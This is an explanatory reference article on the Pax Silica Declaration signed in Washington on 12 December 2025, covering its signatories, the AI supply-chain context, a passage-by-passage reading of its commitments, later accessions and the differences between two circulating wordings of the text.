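# The Pax Silica Declaration of December 2025: text, commitments and signatories

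## The Washington launch and the seven governments that signed

The Pax Silica Declaration is a joint statement of about 500 words on the supply chains behind artificial intelligence (AI). Seven governments signed it in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The non-binding text sets out shared aims for investment, technology and economic security along those chains. It also founded Pax Silica, an initiative led by the US State Department that other governments have since joined. The State Department says the name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for computer chips (*US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race*, The Korea Times).

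### The supply chain behind AI

AI models depend on a long chain of heavy industry. Mines and refineries supply the raw materials. Factories turn silicon wafers into processors and memory chips, using machines that very few companies can build, and other plants package and test the chips. Data centres install the chips by the thousand and use large amounts of electricity to train and run models. In *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, says the real constraints on the AI race are increasingly physical.

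No country controls the whole chip supply chain, but *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counted more than 50 points along it at which a single region controls over 65% of the world market. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD dominate chip design, according to the paper. Taiwan and South Korea make the most advanced wafers, with TSMC producing the logic chips that do the computing and Samsung and SK Hynix producing the memory. Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Packaging and testing happen mainly in China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico.

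China's strongest position is in minerals, above all rare earths, which are metals used in high-performance magnets and parts of the semiconductor industry. Elcano's analysts put China's share of rare-earth mining at 69% and its share of refining at almost 90%, with a near-monopoly over heavy elements such as dysprosium and terbium. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* gives a lower figure for supply, 60%, and a similar figure for refining. Refining matters more here because a new mine in Australia or Brazil does little for a chipmaker's security if the ore still has to go to China for processing.

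By late 2025 the United States and China had both used export controls against each other. The US government had blocked sales of the most advanced processors to China since 2022. In 2023 the Chinese government introduced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals important to chipmakers, and it later extended controls to rare earths. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, China had already used its dominance in rare earths to coerce Japan as well as the United States.

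Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, is in charge of Pax Silica. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said that opponents were weaponising AI supply chains "as tools of political coercion" and that Pax Silica, a new strategic concept, was the American answer. The State Department used milder language in its launch material, citing risks from "coercive dependencies", the importance of fair market practices and partners' demand for closer economic ties. Its spokesperson's office said the initiative was not about isolating others, LatestLY reported.

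American policy towards China was mixed, though. In the week of the summit, President Trump announced that his government would not block sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to Chinese buyers. Heidlage and Kolluru pointed out the coincidence in *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, written for clients of the consultancy BowerGroupAsia. Elcano's analysts see a consistent strategy. On their reading, the US government wants to keep China six to 18 months behind, and selling chips that a newer generation has already overtaken helps to pay for the next one. Pax Silica would then serve the other half of the plan by bringing the countries that hold critical links in the supply chain closer to Washington.

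### The events of 11 and 12 December

The State Department issued a media note on Thursday 11 December announcing that Helberg would open the first Pax Silica summit the next day with a signing ceremony. The department called the initiative its flagship effort on AI and supply-chain security.

Japan and the United States signed a separate document that same Thursday, the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), which Japan's foreign ministry posted. In it, the two governments called economic cooperation an indispensable part of their alliance. They pointed to a recent meeting between Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae and President Trump, and to the memorandums that followed it on critical minerals (those an economy needs and whose supply is easy to disrupt), shipbuilding, and science and technology. Japan welcomed and supported the American effort to engage partners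 through "the new 'Pax Silica' initiative and declaration", and both governments expected to reach out to more partners in the Indo-Pacific and beyond. The statement contains no project, sum of money or deadline. Its practical value was that Japan, the leading country in chipmaking materials, endorsed the declaration before anyone had signed it.

Helberg chaired the summit, which took place on Friday 12 December at the State Department's invitation. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the signing came at the beginning of the meeting, before the discussion of AI supply chains and economic security. The wording must therefore have been final before the delegations began to talk. Singapore's account of the talks was largely commercial. *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax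 Silica Summit* (2025), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, mentions investment in key sectors and new opportunities for leading companies. South Korea's delegate spoke about the whole supply chain, from energy and minerals to logistics, and offered Korean firms' strengths in batteries, semiconductors and energy.

### Who signed, and what each was thought to bring

The governments sent senior officials rather than heads of government. The table lists the representatives named in official statements or The Korea Times. Most of the assessments in the last column come from Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore whom Ang interviewed. Those on American chip design, Japanese materials and venture capital come from Elcano.

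| Signatory | Representative at the summit | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (chair) | Chip design; convenor of the group |
| Japan | Akahori Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs | Advanced chip manufacturing, ultra-pure materials, machinery |
| South Korea | Kim Jina, Second Vice Foreign Minister | Advanced chip manufacturing |
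| Singapore | Chng Kai Fong, Permanent Secretary (Development), Ministry of Digital Development and Information | Data centres, logistics, capital markets, credible regulation |
| Australia | – | Critical minerals |
| United Kingdom | – | Standards-setting, intelligence alignment, venture capital |
| Israel | – | High-end AI, defence-related innovation, venture capital |

The evidence for who personally signed is a little weaker than the table suggests. Japan's foreign ministry published a photograph of Akahori holding the signed document beside the other governments' representatives, and Chng spoke at the signing ceremony. The Korea Times wrote that Kim "represented Korea", which probably means that she signed. The Australian, Japanese and Singaporean governments did not name the officials who signed for Australia, Israel or the United Kingdom.

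Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country in the group. According to Ang, it accounts for around 10% of all chip production, and Amazon and Google have invested in data centres there. Durante called it the kind of "trusted node" the US government was looking for. He also thought a small founding group would make early coordination on sensitive issues easier. Money was probably also a consideration. Elcano's analysts count Singapore as a financial hub and note that British companies raised US$23.6 billion in venture capital in 2025, as much as companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain combined.

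### Those who attended without signing

The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) took part in the summit but did not sign, as The Korea Times and Asia Times reported at the time. Neither government's reason is on record, and Heidlage and Kolluru, writing for clients, called it unclear. Durante, an outside observer, placed the two countries in an "outer ring" of contributors not yet fully aligned with the United States. When the Government of the Netherlands (2026) signed, it gave its reasons for joining but did not explain why it had waited. It added that the European Commission and other EU member states intended to sign soon and that this was important to the Netherlands, so a wish to move together with the rest of the EU may have played some part.

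Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich market economies, had a lesser status. No account says that any of them signed in December. Heidlage and Kolluru call all four observers, and Elcano's analysts call them guests. Asia Times describes Taiwan as a special guest, and Canada and the EU as participants in related discussions.

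Taiwan's place in the arrangement is odd because TSMC makes most of the chips the arrangement is about. Heidlage and Kolluru wrote that two founding members had asked for limits on Taiwan's participation. They cited unnamed sources and did not identify the two members, so the claim is little more than a lead. They could not explain Canada's observer status.

India did not attend the launch. Elcano's analysts attributed its absence, and that of countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia, to a lack of frontier capability at any critical stage of the supply chain. India signed about two months later without having acquired such a capability, which suggests that industrial capability was at most one of the criteria for inclusion.

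### Settling the conflicting lists

Lists of the launch signatories differ, and the document itself does not show which is correct. The copy that Japan's foreign ministry posted has no list of parties and ends in eight blank signature lines, one more than the number of governments that signed.

The best evidence of who signed is what the governments published afterwards, because each had an official in the room and is unlikely to be wrong about its own signature. Japan's foreign ministry and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published statements on 13 December, and Singapore's ministry followed on 14 December. All three name the same seven governments and date the summit to 12 December. The State Department gave the same list when Qatar signed in January 2026. MeriTalk, an American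 outlet on government technology, reported that the department welcomed Qatar alongside Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and counted it as the eighth country.

Most of the discrepancies then have a plausible explanation:

- **The United Kingdom.** The State Department left it out of the media note of 11 December. A note from the day before can only show whom the department expected to sign, and all three later statements include the United Kingdom.
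- **Israel.** Heidlage and Kolluru wrote that five countries signed alongside the United States and that Israel attended without signing. The three governments contradict them, and Israel's representative is in the Japanese photograph. Their arithmetic is also off, since they announce seven allied nations and then name eight.
- **The Netherlands and the UAE as founders.** Elcano's analysts include both among the countries that formed the alliance. So does Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes. Rillera, in *U.S. Launches Pax Silica Initiative to Secure Global AI Supply Chains*, has both countries convening to sign. His eight names are exactly the six foreign signatories plus these two, in other words the summit's full participants apart from the host. It looks as if a list of participants became a list of signatories. Both countries also signed in 2026, which they would have had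 no need to do if they had signed at the launch.
- **The date.** Rillera and Elcano's analysts both give 11 December. That was the day of the State Department's announcement and of the Japan-US statement. Japan's ministry posted the bilateral statement and the declaration in one file, in which 11 December is the only date of signature, so a careful reader could still go wrong.

The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) incorrectly gives the number of signatory states at the December 2025 launch as eleven, although the photograph of the signing above that text has the correct date. The number may come from the total after Sweden joined in March 2026, which was eleven.

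Two later Pax Silica documents have their own lists of signatories, which are easy to confuse with the declaration's. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity, which *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), treats as separate from the declaration. On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven launch signatories plus India, Qatar and the UAE, according to the list in Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). A government missing from that list may still have signed the 2025 declaration. Headlines such as Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could easily be mistaken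 for news of the 2025 declaration.

### Later signatories

Qatar signed on 12 January 2026 and the UAE two days later. India followed in February, Sweden in March, Finland and the Philippines in April, and Norway in May, bringing the total to fourteen. The largest group joined in June, around the second Pax Silica summit. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that it signed on behalf of the EU, and Germany and Greece joined at about the same time. The Dutch government dates its own announcement to 23 July, but the announcement describes the Commission's signature as still to come, and the Commission had reported signing by 25 June, so the month must be a mistake for June. The State Department named ten new signatory countries that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and Helberg gave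 the total as 24 in an interview carried in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). Italy signed on 31 July, and ITIF's count for August is 25. Totals can vary depending on how they treat the EU and observers. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, for example, lists 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after the June summit. A Lithuanian Government Chancellery paper (2026) of 28 August contains a proposal to join, and Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026) reported that the country's foreign minister still spoke of joining as a plan in mid-September. ITIF's 25 is the latest dated total, so the safe figure for December 2026 is "at least 25".

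## What the declaration says, passage by passage

The copy of the declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has twelve short paragraphs and eighteen sentences, and the main subject of every sentence is "we". In ten sentences the signatories affirm, recognise, believe or understand something. The other eight state a vision, support or an intention, using verbs such as "declare", "encourage", "support", "seek", "pursue", "intend" and "will endeavor". After the opening, beliefs and intentions alternate, and some prominent subjects, such as dependence on suppliers, appear only as beliefs. The Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration* has the same wording as the Japanese copy, but NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* carries a longer version.

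### The opening and the list of sectors

The first three paragraphs contain only beliefs. The signatories affirm a commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and recognise that their security depends on a reliable supply chain. They describe AI as a transformative force and expect growth to flow through every level of the AI supply chain, raising demand for energy, critical minerals, manufacturing, hardware, infrastructure and "new markets not yet invented".

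That forecast gives mineral exporters and port operators a reason to join alongside the chipmakers. Helberg likewise said in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing* (2026) on 5 January that growth would come from mining, energy and chip manufacturing as well as large language models.

In the fourth paragraph, the signatories declare a "shared vision" of a deeper partnership through common efforts on investment security practices (government screening of investments for national security risks), infrastructure and incentives. The text contains no examples of incentives. Helberg gave tariffs, tax relief on capital spending and faster permits as American examples in *Fireside Discussion with Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (2026), a transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS.

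The fifth paragraph contains the list for which the declaration is best known. The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on the "strategic stacks" of the technology supply chain, a stack being a set of technologies in which each layer depends on those beneath it. The list has eight items:

- software applications and platforms
- frontier foundation models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models
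- networks and other communications infrastructure
- semiconductors and compute, meaning the chips and data centres that supply processing power for AI
- advanced manufacturing
- logistics for moving goods
- the refining and processing of minerals
- energy

Compute and logistics appear nowhere else in the document. Critical minerals appear once earlier, in a statement that demand for them will grow. So the specific commitment on compute, minerals and logistics is to encourage partnership, and the text leaves open whether governments or companies should make the effort. Mining is not on the list, although the words "including, but not limited to" allow for it.

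*India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026), a commentary for the research centre Carnegie India, argues that the declaration was always more about AI than about semiconductors. Bhandari counts seven mentions of AI and one of semiconductors. The published text has only five references to AI, counting the full term and its abbreviation as one, but it still mentions AI more often than semiconductors. This is weak evidence for the argument, since several of the other items on the declaration's list are inputs to chips.

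### Private companies and the "full stack"

The signatories next say they believe in the "creative and financial power of private industry". They seek "scalable approaches" to supply-chain security that draw on the complementary strengths of companies in their economies. Helberg later said in an interview at the Hudson Institute that governments would remove obstacles and create incentives, and private companies would run the projects. The signatories also support a "shared and trusted ecosystem" of AI developers and vendors that would renew older industries. A steelmaker buying software from an AI company in a partner country would be one example.

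The eighth paragraph combines a promise of access with the belief that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies" and finding reliable suppliers committed to fair market practices. The declaration sets no threshold for when a dependency becomes excessive, and it does not include the "dependency caps" that Helberg talked about at the Hudson Institute. Those caps, which would be lowered over time, could for instance limit the share of a mineral that a country may buy from a single source.

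The signatories promise that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the "full stack of technological advancements" behind the AI economy. A government that wants an AI service for its hospitals, for example, needs processors, servers, a data centre with enough electricity, network equipment, a model and an application that doctors can use. If it can buy only the processors, it still lacks most of the service. American officials described a strategy in December 2025 that covered data centres, energy, minerals and supply chains as well as chips, according to Ommcom News' *Pax Silica Signals US Shift From Chips To Full AI Stack* (2025). Helberg's list at CSIS ran from energy and minerals through machinery and manufacturing to models and apps.

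Bhandari sees this promise as a reversal of American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and put India in the second, where buyers needed a licence for advanced chips. The US government rescinded the rule in May. Bhandari notes that the declaration's promise has no licensing requirements attached "yet".

Buyers still need licences. On 17 December, five days after the signing, Helberg confirmed that the State Department still took part in reviews of every export licence for advanced chips, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. The declaration does not exempt signatories' companies from that process. Bhandari also wants the United States to promise countries that adopt its technology not to withdraw it arbitrarily, but the declaration contains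 no such promise.

### Dumping, enforcement and networks

The ninth paragraph is about trade. The signatories understand the importance of addressing non-market practices, meaning state measures that let firms sell at lower prices than a market would allow. They single out overcapacity and dumping. An industry has overcapacity when its factories can make far more than customers will buy at a price that covers costs. Dumping is selling goods abroad for less than they sell for at home or cost to make.

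Suppose a new refinery in Australia must charge $100 a kilogram to stay in business, and a subsidised foreign producer with surplus stock sells at $60. The Australian refinery closes, or investors never build it, and the foreign producer can then raise its price. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, described this pattern at the CSIS event, saying that Chinese producers undercut an American company just as it is starting up. Helberg added that one country makes 85% of the world's smartphones, more than half of its older types of chip and 90 to 100% of its refined minerals. The last figure looks too high for minerals in general, because it exceeds even Elcano's estimate of China's share of rare-earth refining.

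The signatories call coordination "essential" here. Without it, an exporter facing a duty on dumped metal in one country can send the metal to the country next door. In the tenth paragraph they "intend" to take "complementary actions as appropriate", which leaves each government free to choose its own measure, such as imposing a duty or guaranteeing a refinery's sales. The news site Decode39 reported that the December summit covered joint responses to overcapacity and dumping, along with long-term offtake arrangements, in which a customer agrees in advance to buy a producer's output.

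The ninth paragraph also contains the passage closest to export controls, although the declaration never uses that term. The signatories consider it important to help one another enforce "our respective policies" for keeping sensitive technology and critical infrastructure out of the wrong hands. The word "respective" means that each country keeps its own rules. For example, if a trader tried to route a restricted Japanese chipmaking machine through Singapore to a buyer barred under Japanese law, Singapore's customs officers could pass the shipping records to Japan without Singapore adopting Japan's list of restricted goods. In remarks to Politico quoted by Asia Times, Helberg described a more ambitious process for "aligning our export controls".

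In late January 2026, Helberg said at the Hudson Institute that the partners still needed to agree on which technologies count as sensitive and which infrastructure counts as critical. He gave the example of a partner's largest port, which he did not want a foreign military to control.

The eleventh paragraph covers cables and data centres, and in it the signatories "seek to build and deploy trusted information networks". This goes a little further than the encouragement in the fifth paragraph, since the signatories themselves are to do the building. In the last paragraph they "pursue" a comprehensive economic partnership and an "economic security order" based on trust, complementary technology and shared interests.

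### The pledges by subject

The examples in the last column are illustrations of steps that would fit the wording. The declaration contains none of them.

| Subject | Verb in the text | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and semiconductors | "encourage" efforts to partner | Help a partner country's chipmaker to build a factory |
| Minerals refining and processing | "encourage" | Guarantee purchases from a new refinery |
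| Transport logistics | "encourage" | Speed up customs checks on chipmaking materials |
| Energy | "encourage" | Invest with a partner in power for data centres |
| AI models and software | "encourage"; "support" a trusted ecosystem | Open public contracts to partner countries' developers |
| Data centres, cables and other networks | "encourage"; "seek to build and deploy" | Set security conditions for suppliers of an undersea cable |
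| Access to the full stack | "will endeavor to provide" | Decide partners' export licence applications faster |
| Dependence on suppliers | "believe" that security requires reducing it | Pay for a second source of a scarce metal |
| Non-market practices | "understand the importance" of addressing them; "intend" to act | Investigate dumping at the same time as a partner |
| Protection of sensitive technology | "understand the importance" of cooperation | Share evidence about smugglers |
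| Investment security | "declare" a shared vision; "intend" to enhance it | Warn a partner about a buyer that has failed screening |

The signatories state their beliefs about dependence and sensitive technology, but they do not state any intention to act that mentions either by name. The tenth paragraph's general intention to strengthen "economic and national security cooperation" is broad enough to cover both.

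### Who decides whom to trust

The declaration applies the word "trusted" to AI vendors, partners and information networks but never defines it. The closest it comes is a reference to suppliers "committed to fair market practices", just before the promise of access. That phrase concerns how a supplier trades, so it would not help a government judge whether a cable is safe from espionage.

The declaration also does not state whether a country becomes a trusted partner by signing, so the signatories could extend access to Taiwan, which attended the launch as a guest, or withhold some access from one another. A "partner" might also be a company.

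In practice the decision would probably fall to whichever government controls the technology. The Dutch government, for example, can restrict exports of ASML's lithography machines, and the US government can restrict exports of Nvidia's processors. Because American companies dominate chip design, Washington's opinion would matter most. Helberg's remarks also suggest this. Kyiv Post reported that he said on 17 December that the State Department judged possible members on their alignment with American geopolitical priorities and on what they could contribute to the supply chain. At the Hudson Institute he described the approach as "trust but verify". Partners would have to adopt "pretty strict standards" and safeguards, which he did not list, and for the time being the United States was "involved in everything".

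These are one government's criteria, and the declaration does not oblige Japan or the United Kingdom to share them. It has no procedure for cases where, for example, South Korea trusts a supplier that the United States does not.

### What the text leaves out

Asia Times and HIIA, a Hungarian foreign-policy institute, both note that the declaration does not name China, but they still read Pax Silica as a response to Chinese power. Helberg told Politico in December that the group would discuss "how we compete with China in AI", but at the Hudson Institute he called Pax Silica an America strategy and denied that it was a China strategy. The declaration's general wording probably made signing easier for governments whose companies sell a great deal to China.

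The passage on non-market practices names no country and doesn't define the term, so it could apply to the signatories themselves. Asia Times describes Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese chipmaker, as a public-private national project, and reports that South Korea plans ten new semiconductor factories. The declaration gives no way to distinguish this kind of industrial policy from the kind it criticises.

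The declaration also contains no sum of money, deadline or production target. The figures now in circulation belong to a later stage. Bureaucracy Times connects a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million cargo-verification project in Panama with the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, and raises questions about how the partners will finance and monitor them. The 2025 text does not provide for a secretariat, working groups or a schedule of meetings. The San Francisco text provides for five working groups, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes the San Francisco text's aim as stronger action against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

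The declaration contains no membership criteria and no procedure for joining or leaving. Bean reports the criticism that membership is inconsistent because it excludes Canada and Mexico, but without criteria this can't be tested against the text.

The declaration addresses AI safety in a single phrase, in the second paragraph, where the signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security and prosperity. They do not define such systems or mention testing, incident reports or limits on dangerous capabilities. Given the setting, they may have been thinking of foreign control of equipment at least as much as the behaviour of AI models.

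The declaration does not call for lighter regulation. Helberg has, but a government can sign the declaration without endorsing his view. In January he criticised the European Union's AI Act for regulating the technology as a whole instead of particular uses, and he welcomed Dutch and OECD cooperation in Pax Silica as a way to align technology policy. In February he said that Pax Silica would promote a "pro-innovation, pro-adoption approach to AI policy", New India Abroad reported.

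### Claims that come from the State Department

The State Department issued a fact sheet with the declaration, and many accounts of Pax Silica draw on both. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* (2025), an agency report, reproduces much of the fact sheet. Some of the fact sheet's sentences match the signed text almost word for word, so the differences are easy to miss. The table compares the main claims from the fact sheet and Helberg with the closest passages in the declaration.

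| Claim about Pax Silica | Where it comes from | Closest passage in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Countries "will partner" on strategic stacks | Fact sheet, in Lokmat Times | They "encourage efforts to partner" |
| Joint projects in chip design and packaging, power grids and other fields | Fact sheet, in Lokmat Times | A list of sectors, with no projects |
| New joint ventures and co-investment | Fact sheet, in Lokmat Times; Helberg, in Ommcom News | A belief in mobilising private industry |
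| Protection of technology from "countries of concern" | Fact sheet, in Lokmat Times | Protection from "undue access, influence, or control", with no country specified |
| Aligned export controls | Helberg, in Asia Times | Cooperation on enforcing "respective policies" |
| Stopping China from buying ports and major roads | Helberg, in Asia Times | "Enhancing investment security" |
| Selection of members by alignment with US priorities | Helberg, in Kyiv Post | None |
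| Preferential market access for minerals | Helberg, at the Hudson Institute | None |

The State Department wrote in its fact sheet that the countries "affirmed" their intention to pursue joint ventures, but that intention is not in the declaration they signed. The fact sheet is not necessarily wrong on these points, because the countries may well have affirmed the intention in the talks that followed the signing.

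Some press reports attribute the State Department's words to the declaration. IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*, for example, cites the "official declaration" as describing Pax Silica as the department's "flagship effort on AI and supply chain security". Asia Times found that sentence on the department's website, and it is not in the declaration's published text.

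## The two wordings in circulation

The declaration circulates in two wordings. The governments of Japan, Australia and Lithuania posted the shorter one. The news site NE Global printed the longer one and labeled it the complete declaration in the heading. The longer wording has about 70 more words, 50 of them in a paragraph about President Trump that the shorter one lacks. The list of sectors and the promise of access to the "full stack" are identical in both. Most of the differences are in the passages on trade, sensitive technology and networks, where the longer wording comes closer to naming China.

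Anyone quoting the declaration should use the published text, because signatory governments posted it and the longer wording has no known official source.

### The differences

The table compares Japan's copy of the published text with the longer wording.

| Passage | Published text | Longer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | No counterpart | A paragraph recalling President Trump's call for "a new era of international economic diplomacy" |
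| Shared vision | "shared efforts on investment security practices, infrastructure, and incentives" | "shared incentives, infrastructure, and investment security practices" |
| Dependence on suppliers | "excessive dependencies" | "coercive dependencies" |
| Market distortions | "overcapacity" | "state-backed overcapacity" |
| Enforcement | "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" | "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies" |
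| Sensitive technology | "undue access, influence, or control" | The same words, then "by countries or entities of concern" |
| Action on trade | "non-market policies and practices" | "non-market policies and practices of third countries" |
| Investment | "enhancing investment security" | "cooperating on investment security" |
| Networks | "trusted information networks" | "only trusted information networks" |
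| Control of networks | No counterpart | "free from control of countries with countries or entities of concern" |

The extra paragraph follows the opening sentence. In it, the signatories recall Trump's call for the United States to lead this new era and to forge alliances that would, among other things, "strengthen the prosperity of America and its allies and partners". The paragraph contains no pledge, but it would have six foreign governments endorse an American president's programme by name. The published text names no person or country, so a government can sign it without taking a position on Trump.

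A dependency is "excessive" when a country relies too heavily on any one source, and "coercive" when the supplier can use it to extract concessions, as the Chinese government can with rare earths. An American company that has all its processors made in Taiwan depends excessively on Taiwan, since an earthquake could stop deliveries, but Taiwan is not coercing it. The published text is the broader of the two on this point. A European signatory could even cite it as a reason to rely less on American cloud companies, though the State Department probably did not intend that.

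The trade passages are also narrower in the longer wording. "State-backed overcapacity" leaves out factories that private investors overbuilt on their own, and "third countries" leaves out the signatories. If South Korean subsidies led to a glut of memory chips, the published text's intention to address non-market practices would cover that case, but the longer wording would not, because South Korea is a signatory.

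On enforcement, "coordinating" is slightly stronger than "cooperation on". Customs services can cooperate just by sharing shipping records, but to coordinate they would have to plan together, for instance to search one smuggler's cargo in two ports on the same day. Each country keeps its own rules under either wording.

The words "countries or entities of concern" matter more. In the published text, the undue access could come from anyone, including a criminal group or a friendly government's spies. The longer wording limits the passage to a class of adversaries. It does not list them, but the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, uses a similar term, "foreign countries of concern", for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An American official would probably read the phrase with that list in mind, but a Singaporean official might not, so the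 signatories would have had to settle whose list applied.

The pledge on networks changes the most. Under the published text, a government that lays a trusted undersea cable has done what it said it would seek to do, even if it buys Chinese equipment for its rural mobile network. In the other version, the word "only" means that buying the equipment would conflict with the pledge if the government regarded the Chinese supplier as untrusted. The added reference to "entities" would also let a government exclude a company without first showing that a foreign state controls it. Both versions commit governments merely to "seek" these aims.

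The change to the shared vision is minor. "Shared incentives" suggests a joint scheme, such as a tax credit open to companies from every signatory country, while "shared efforts on" incentives could mean separate national schemes.

Neither wording names China, but Asia Times still read the published text as aimed at China. The longer wording makes that reading easier, since it refers to coercive dependencies, state-backed overcapacity and countries of concern, all standard American complaints about China. A government defending its signature to Beijing could point out that the text it posted has no category of hostile country.

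### The variation in Australia's copy

The official copies differ in only one place, in the tenth paragraph. Those from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Government of Lithuania have "enhancing investment security", while the copy from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has "cooperating on investment security". Only the Australian wording implies working with other governments, since a government can enhance its own screening alone by reviewing more foreign takeovers. The difference has little practical effect, because the same sentence opens with an intention to strengthen economic and security cooperation.

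The variation is a clue to where the longer wording came from, because the longer wording also has "cooperating on". Two people could have arrived at the phrase independently, but it seems likelier that the Australian department worked from a slightly earlier file than the Japanese ministry did, and that the longer wording also descends from an earlier file. If so, the longer wording has some connection with the official drafting and is not a journalist's invention. However, this inference rests on only two words.

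### Where the copies come from

Japan's copy is probably the closest to the document the delegates signed, because it has signature lines at the end. Australia's is the text of a web page dated 13 December 2025, so this wording was public within a day of the summit. Lithuania was a prospective member rather than a launch signatory, so its copy is presumably the text the United States offers to newcomers.

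The evidence for the wording of the State Department's own copy is second-hand. Michael Novick's essay *Pax Silica*, written for the activist group Anti-Racist Action Los Angeles, quotes the declaration at length and cites the department's website. The essay describes events of May 2026. Its quotation matches the published text at six of the ten points in the table, including "enhancing investment security", and omits the passages that contain the other four. The department's site therefore very probably had the published text by the middle of 2026.

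It is not known what text the site carried on the day of the signing. Asia Times quoted the published text in its article on the summit but did not give its source. An agency report of 13 December in Lokmat Times quotes only the declaration's last sentence, which is the same in both wordings, so the quotation does not show which one the report used.

It is also unclear which wording the British, South Korean, Israeli and Indian governments hold. If they signed the same document as Japan, they have the published text, but without an official copy from any of the four, this is an assumption. Bhandari's count of references to AI fits neither wording, so it does not help identify India's copy.

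NE Global does not say where it got the longer wording. Its article borrows much of the State Department's language and wrongly lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as signing at the launch. The longer wording also contains an obvious slip, "countries with countries or entities of concern", which looks like an unfinished edit. Seven governments are unlikely to have signed a one-page statement containing that phrase.

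### Whether the longer wording was a draft

No source explains why the two wordings differ, or states that the longer one was an American draft that was softened at the partners' request before they signed.

The idea of an American draft is plausible. The phrases "coercive dependencies" and "countries of concern" both appear in the State Department's fact sheet, and the paragraph on Trump resembles a line in NE Global's article that presents Pax Silica as advancing his call for "a new era of economic statecraft". Haste may also have played a part. *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, from the Washington think tank ORF America, reports that unnamed experts and officials considered the summit's preparation very rushed. An outdated file could easily reach a journalist in those conditions. But someone outside government could also have altered the text, using the fact sheet's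 vocabulary.

There is less evidence that the partners softened the wording. American officials may have changed the phrases on their own initiative to make the declaration acceptable to more countries. Japan's conduct also fits badly with the idea that the partners refused to have Trump in the text, since the Japan-US statement of 11 December names him and refers to a "Golden Age" of the alliance. Still, the Japanese government may have been happier with such language in a bilateral statement than in a text for seven governments.

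### Phrases that seem to come from the longer wording

Commentary that clearly relies on the longer wording is hard to find. Several articles contain phrases missing from the published text, but the most likely source of those phrases is usually the State Department's fact sheet.

Christopher Cytera's article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes Pax Silica as a response to "countries of concern" and puts the phrase in quotation marks. That exact phrase appears in the fact sheet but not in Japan's copy, and the longer wording has "countries or entities of concern". The quotation is therefore weak evidence that Cytera used the longer wording. A quotation that included "entities" would be much better evidence.

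*Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, mentions "state-subsidised overcapacity", which is close to another of the distinctive phrases. But it is not a quotation, and the expression is very common in writing about Chinese industry.

Some criticism depends on words that are in neither version. Howell (2026), in *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage*, objects to the aim of denying "hostile nations" access to AI, and warns that the United States could apply that label to any country that steps out of line, "from, say, South Africa to Spain". The phrase "hostile nations" comes from a statement by Labour Friends of Israel, a British political group, and is closer to the fact sheet than to the declaration. Howell's worry would have some basis in the longer wording, under which somebody has to decide which countries are of concern.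 The published text has no such category, but it leaves open who counts as a trusted partner, and a government could use that gap to much the same effect.

Other writers treat the State Department's whole web page as the declaration. Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) quotes Helberg as saying "in the declaration" that the 21st century "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it", but the remark is in neither wording. According to Bertrand's *The Pax Silica Con* (2026), the remark is at the top of the web page, which probably explains the mistake.

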